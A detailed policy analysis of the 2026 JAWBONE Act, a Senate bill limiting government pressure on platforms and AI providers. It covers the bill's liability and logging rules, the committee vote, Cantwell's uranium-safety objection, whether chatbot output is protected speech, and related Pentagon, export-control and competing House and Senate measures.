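An official who lost would usually not pay. The Justice Department would have to defend any employee who asked, and the government would cover the judgment. If the court found that the employee had acted in a "willful and wanton manner", the employee would lose that cover and have to repay the cost of the defence, though Cato mentions only the legal costs. Indemnity protects a junior employee who words an email badly, but it also weakens the deterrent. How much it does so depends on how courts read "willful and wanton", which the bill does not define. Most threats are deliberate, and a court would have to decide whether an ordinary deliberate threat is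 also "wanton".

State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. R Street supports the bill but thinks this provision most needs narrowing, because elected attorneys general could combine thousands of claims against the other party's appointees. That seems likely, given that two states brought *Murthy*. But a state can also afford a long case over many small injuries that few users would find worth suing over on their own.

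### The log of officials' messages

The bill's transparency rules apply to far more messages than its ban does. An official's message to a broadcaster, platform or AI provider is a "covered communication" if it concerns what the company does, or fails to do, about expression on or from its service, even if the message contains no threat or request. "Expression" means any speech, text, images, video or other information, whether or not the First Amendment protects it. Covered communications include phone calls and meetings, as well as messages about a company's standards, processes and policies. An official who asked a developer to change its usage rules would therefore have to report the request even if the change were not a content action.

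The log excludes properly classified information, messages about child sexual abuse material, and anything within the three exceptions. It also excludes the company's replies, because the definition covers only what officials send.

NIST would have a year to write standards for keeping these records, and OSTP would then require agencies to adopt them. At least every 120 days, each agency would send OSTP's portal any new or previously unreported messages that it found through "reasonable efforts", including reports by its own employees. OSTP would publish a searchable description of each message, identifying every express or implied request for a content action. It could redact details that freedom-of-information law exempts, but would have to mark the reason. The chairs and ranking members of the Senate and House commerce committees would get the full records at least once a year.

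Cato would prefer that the messages themselves be published, because a summary depends on the judgment of whoever writes it. Techdirt expects a "compliance headache" but thinks the log would show that most contact between officials and platforms is routine. A user who found a relevant entry could use it to start a lawsuit.

Companies could file complaints through the same website. OSTP would have 15 days to forward a valid complaint to the inspector general of the official's agency and to the leaders of the two committees. The bill lets companies complain "without retaliation" but sets no separate penalty for retaliating. Inspectors general would also audit their agencies' reporting every two years. Oversight would be weakest at the White House, which has no inspector general and whose own science office would run the website. Cato also notes that an official who failed to report a message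 would face no clear punishment.

### An invented case: vaccine answers

Suppose an official at the Department of Health and Human Services dislikes a chatbot's statement that a vaccine is safe for most adults. The official privately emails the company to say the department "may have to look into" the company's health products unless the answer changes.

The official is acting in an official role, and the company is an AI provider in the United States. The email implies an unfavourable action, which meets the definition of coercion. Several factors support that reading, including the department's authority over some health products, the reference to consequences and the lack of a disclaimer. Changing the answer would alter information that the chatbot generates. A person's statement that a vaccine is safe would normally be protected speech, so the government's best defence may be to argue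 that a chatbot's answer isn't protected in the same way.

The exception for investigations probably would not apply, because the official has only hinted at an investigation. Even if the department had already opened a real inquiry into the company's health products, it would still have to prove that the email was part of that inquiry and did not violate the First Amendment.

The company could sue whether or not it changed the answer. If the company did change it, a user might sue too, but would need to show a concrete injury, and the damages for a worse answer could be tiny. The department should also log the email, although the official who made the threat is the person best placed to report it.

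Now suppose the official instead writes that a new study contradicts the chatbot's figures, attaches the study and asks the company to consider correcting the answer. The email adds that the request has no legal force and that the department will take no action if the company declines. The department has the same authority as before, but a suit should fail because the message contains useful facts, a disclaimer and no threat. The disclaimer would count for much less if a colleague phoned the same afternoon to mention an investigation. Even without such a call, the department would have to report the email to the portal, and OSTP would publish a summary showing that a federal official had asked for a change to the chatbot's answer.

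## The dispute over safety requests and the bill's reach

The JAWBONE Act won support from groups that seldom back the same legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for the JAWBONE Act* includes endorsements from the ACLU, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, Americans for Tax Reform, and the Internet Accountability Project, which denounced "unelected Deep State bureaucrats". FIRE blamed administrations of both parties, while several conservative groups mentioned only Biden's. Most of the statements mention AI only in passing or not at all, and none comes from an organisation that works mainly on AI safety.

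EFF was more guarded. It thanked the two senators and hoped the bill would strike the right balance, but warned that treating every agency message as unconstitutional would chill "valuable, good-faith engagement". Techdirt rejects Cruz's account of the Biden years but called the bill "not bad" and predicted that the Trump administration would face many lawsuits under it.

### The committee vote

Three Democrats, Brian Schatz, Edward Markey and Jacky Rosen, joined the Republicans in the 18–10 vote on 16 September, Roll Call reported. In the same vote, senators adopted Cruz's replacement text, which limited the exception for investigations and enforcement to federal law. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, welcomed the result as a step towards protecting platforms from "backroom pressure". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect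 Against Government Jawboning* (2026) urged the full Senate to act quickly.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted a remedy for people whose speech the government had suppressed, but she objected to the one in the bill. Her amendment would have removed the references to communications with AI providers and dropped the public portal. It would also have required a judge to find that any consent decree under the bill served the public interest. This requirement addresses a real risk, because an administration that agrees with the people suing it can settle on terms that bind its successors.

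The committee voted 15–13 against an amendment that would have taken AI out of the bill. The committee has 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats, so the totals match a party-line split. If members did vote along party lines, the three Democrats who later backed the bill had voted for the amendment.

### Cantwell's uranium example

Cantwell argued that the enforcement exception helps only officials who have a federal law to enforce, and Congress has passed few laws about AI. Her example was an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She said this would be a content action "with no existing federal law behind it", so the request could be illegal and the employee could be sued.

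There is good reason to worry about this. The employee wouldn't have to make a threat, because the bill's definition of coercion includes implying that an unfavourable action is possible. The Energy Department runs national laboratories whose contracts and computers AI companies want, so a private call from the department about a grave danger could easily sound like a veiled threat. The court would also weigh whether the company then acted against its own policies. The employee would have to prove that an exception applied, and under the substitute version of the bill, state AI safety laws no longer help with that. Even a failed lawsuit could take months, and colleagues who saw it might hesitate to call the next developer.

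Cruz disagreed with Cantwell's interpretation but promised that, once the bill had left the committee, he would work with her on how it applies to AI. But he maintained that the government should not be able to take down disfavoured opinions under "the expansive and phony pretense of safety or national security".

Cruz has the better reading of the text on Cantwell's example as worded, because asking is not coercing, though no court has interpreted it. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) include the aim of "maintaining the ability of the government to inform and persuade". Two of the listed factors would favor an employee who explained the danger and added that the company was free to refuse. Someone could still sue, but a judge should dismiss the case.

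There is also more federal law on the subject Cantwell chose than she acknowledged. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about producing enriched uranium as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. It is a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government can ask a court to stop the disclosure. The government did so in 1979, and a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

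If a model gave out detailed designs for enrichment equipment, an official could probably open an investigation under existing law and rely on the enforcement exception. But there would be no law to enforce if the model gave only a textbook account of how a centrifuge separates isotopes, which the government declassified long ago and the First Amendment would almost certainly protect in a book.

Biology and computer security are harder cases, because neither has a secrecy law as broad as the nuclear one. A model might explain how to make a virus more transmissible using only published papers. Federal law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends it to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the student does. A chatbot answering a stranger would rarely meet either condition. An official could still ask the developer to block the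 answer, but one who threatened the developer's contracts might break the JAWBONE Act. Under *Vullo*, that threat would probably be unconstitutional already, and the bill's main change would be a right to damages.

The bill may still restrict officials more than the Constitution does in an emergency. Courts sometimes let the government restrict protected speech when it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act. The JAWBONE Act has no equivalent exception, so as written it could make a threat that prevented a catastrophe unlawful if the threat had no basis in a federal statute. This problem is narrower than the one Cantwell described, and removing AI from the bill altogether seems a larger change than it requires. Congress could instead write an exception for a short list of catastrophic risks, although officials would then have a reason to interpret the list too broadly.

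### Logging safety tests

The log is more likely than the lawsuits to affect ordinary safety work. The Energy Department employee's request would be a covered communication even if it were polite, because it concerns what an AI system tells its users. Any classified details would stay out of the log, and the definition of classified information that the bill borrows expressly includes Restricted Data. But the exclusion applies only "to the extent" that a message is classified, so the department would normally have to log the rest.

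CAISI would face this constantly because it tests developers' models, under voluntary agreements, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If its staff told a developer that a certain kind of prompt defeats the model's safeguards and suggested a fix, then on a plain reading of the bill, CAISI would have to report that message and OSTP would publish a summary identifying the requested change. The bill has no general exemption for safety or national security.

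OSTP could redact confidential business information that the government obtained from a company, but that exemption may not cover a flaw that CAISI's own testers found. A summary need not include the prompt, though even a vague description could help attackers find the flaw. The sponsors could allow agencies to delay publication until the developer has fixed the flaw, as security researchers commonly do.

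The ban on coercion poses less risk to CAISI because CAISI cannot punish a developer that ignores its advice. However, it is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports of advanced technology, and a plaintiff would surely mention those powers.

A log would also help CAISI somewhat. Outsiders have had little evidence to check Cruz's charge that Biden officials forced developers into tests. A log would at least show whether officials were asking about weapons or politics.

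### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

Cantwell's objection and Cruz's bill both depend on the unsettled premise that the First Amendment protects what a model generates. Without that protection, a request about uranium could not violate the ban.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, on the arguments before her, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, and the judge did let it invoke its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling was preliminary and, as a trial court decision, does not bind other judges. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

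The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as the platform's own expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether that would still hold if a company handed those choices to an AI tool. The argument for protecting chatbots is that developers make similar choices when they train a model and write its rules. The Cato Institute takes this view, describing AI tools as speech that represents "the views and choices of their developers". But no one at the company chose the particular sentence a user received, and the company may not want it.

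Users' rights may be a better basis for protecting what AI systems say. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only if the recipient asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer about vaccines could be protected because someone wants to read it. If courts accept that, most of the JAWBONE Act's AI provisions would work even if a model has no speech rights and its developer has weak ones. But the reasoning would also protect a user's interest in reading a lawful explanation of uranium enrichment.

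### Contracts, a blacklisting and export controls

Officials can also pressure AI companies through formal powers. Judging by its text, it is unclear how the bill would apply to those powers, as three actions by the Trump administration show.

The "woke AI" order is the easiest of the three, because the official-use exception would allow most of its contract terms. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a demand that a vendor could meet only by retraining a model it also offers to the public. The government would say that the demand directly related to official use, and a user of the public chatbot would reply that it also affected people well outside government. The bill doesn't specify how to treat a demand that does both.

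The Pentagon had a more serious dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces it to the company's request for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Cruz said in March 2026 that he had seen no basis for a full ban.

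In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

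A designation like this is plainly a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action". Anthropic would still have trouble suing under the JAWBONE Act, because the bill bans only coercion meant to bring about a content action. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude. Anthropic could argue that this meant adding answers the model would otherwise refuse to give, but the government would reply that it was giving directions about its own official use. If the motive was to punish the company for its public statements, there may be no content action. The bill is aimed at officials who want different speech from a company's service, and it poorly covers retaliation for the company's own statements. The First Amendment already forbids such retaliation, as the California ruling shows.

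The export controls came a day after Cruz and Wyden introduced their bill. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) records that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic blocked both models for all users. The Cato Institute complained that the administration had "effectively forced" the shutdown without any public explanation.

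The JAWBONE Act might apply here, since a content action includes limiting a user's interaction with an AI system. The department would answer that it was enforcing export law, but it would have to prove that and also prove that its directive did not violate the First Amendment. Export-control decisions are largely exempt from the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency, so a new right to sue could matter a good deal. But a court might find that the directive was meant to keep a powerful technology from foreigners, not to change what anyone said.

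The Cato Institute argues that the episode shows formal powers can do more damage to speech than pressure over particular content. It wants Congress to restrict all the executive powers that officials could turn against AI developers, including tariffs and emergency declarations. Cato is clearly right about scale. An official who pressures a company about vaccines may change some answers, whereas this directive led to the loss of every answer from two models. However, the directive covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone else, perhaps because it could not check every user's nationality. A formal order also leaves a document that a company can challenge in court, unlike a phone call. Cato's point is therefore a reason to address formal powers as well as jawboning.

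### Other bills

Senator Eric Schmitt, who as Missouri's attorney general filed the lawsuit that became *Murthy*, has proposed penalising the companies. According to Sen. Schmitt's office (2026), his COLLUDE Act would strip Section 230 protection from social media companies that censor speech at the government's behest. PolicySoup's *COLLUDE Act* summarises the bill as covering restrictions on political speech that follow a communication from a government actor. A platform could therefore lose its protection after a polite request, while the official who made the request would face no penalty. Unlike the JAWBONE Act, the COLLUDE Act exempts legitimate national security communications. At the September markup, Schmitt said that Cruz had agreed to put the bill on the agenda for the committee's next markup.

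Rep. Harriet Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act is the closest House proposal, though it is not a companion to Cruz's Senate bill, the JAWBONE Act. It reaches beyond coercion, but Hageman's office says its ban on altering outputs applies only to changes based on viewpoint, ideology or religious belief. A request to block enrichment instructions is based on none of these, so it would probably be legally safer under Hageman's bill than under Cruz's. Her bill would also forbid officials to seek information about users' prompts in order to surveil or penalise lawful expression, which the JAWBONE Act does not address.

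A 269-page House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do much less about jawboning than Cruz's bill. Section 141 would have the Commerce Department study how the government deals with AI platforms and how Congress might respond. The Cato Institute thinks another study is not enough, given how much research already exists. The department is also an odd choice to run the study, since it would be examining its own conduct.

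Other parts of the same draft bear on Cantwell's objection. Developers of the largest models would have to write plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit to audits by organisations that CAISI licensed. Knowingly false statements about those plans could bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. An official who questioned a developer about its plan would then have a federal law to enforce, and so might qualify for an exception under the JAWBONE Act. Cato fears that such rules would push developers to block lawful answers to pass audits, and wants the standards to be neutral about content outside a short list of catastrophic harms.

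Some senators would go further and make testing of advanced AI mandatory. Bill text from Sen. Blackburn's office would create an evaluation programme and penalise developers that refuse to take part. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar programme in September 2025, to be run by the Energy Department. Cantwell's hypothetical employee would then be working under a statute written for such testing. But that statute would not automatically authorise officials to demand a particular change to a model's answers, so Congress would have to grant that power explicitly.

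### Where the bill stands

The JAWBONE Act has not become law. Between the September markup and 19 November, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News* (2026) announced that the Senate had passed four other measures Cruz had introduced or sponsored, on college sports, weather forecasting, boxing and illegal fishing. It listed no floor vote on the JAWBONE Act. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

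Relations on the committee have also worsened. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *FCC pick advanced by Senate Commerce after Democratic boycott* that Democrats boycotted its 18 November meeting over a nominee to the FCC. A Democratic aide questioned whether the Republicans had a quorum without them. The quorum dispute does not affect the JAWBONE Act, because the committee approved it two months earlier with Democrats voting. But Cruz acknowledged at the meeting that Democrats will control the Senate in January. He will then lose the chairmanship, and Cantwell, as the senior Democrat, is in line to take it.
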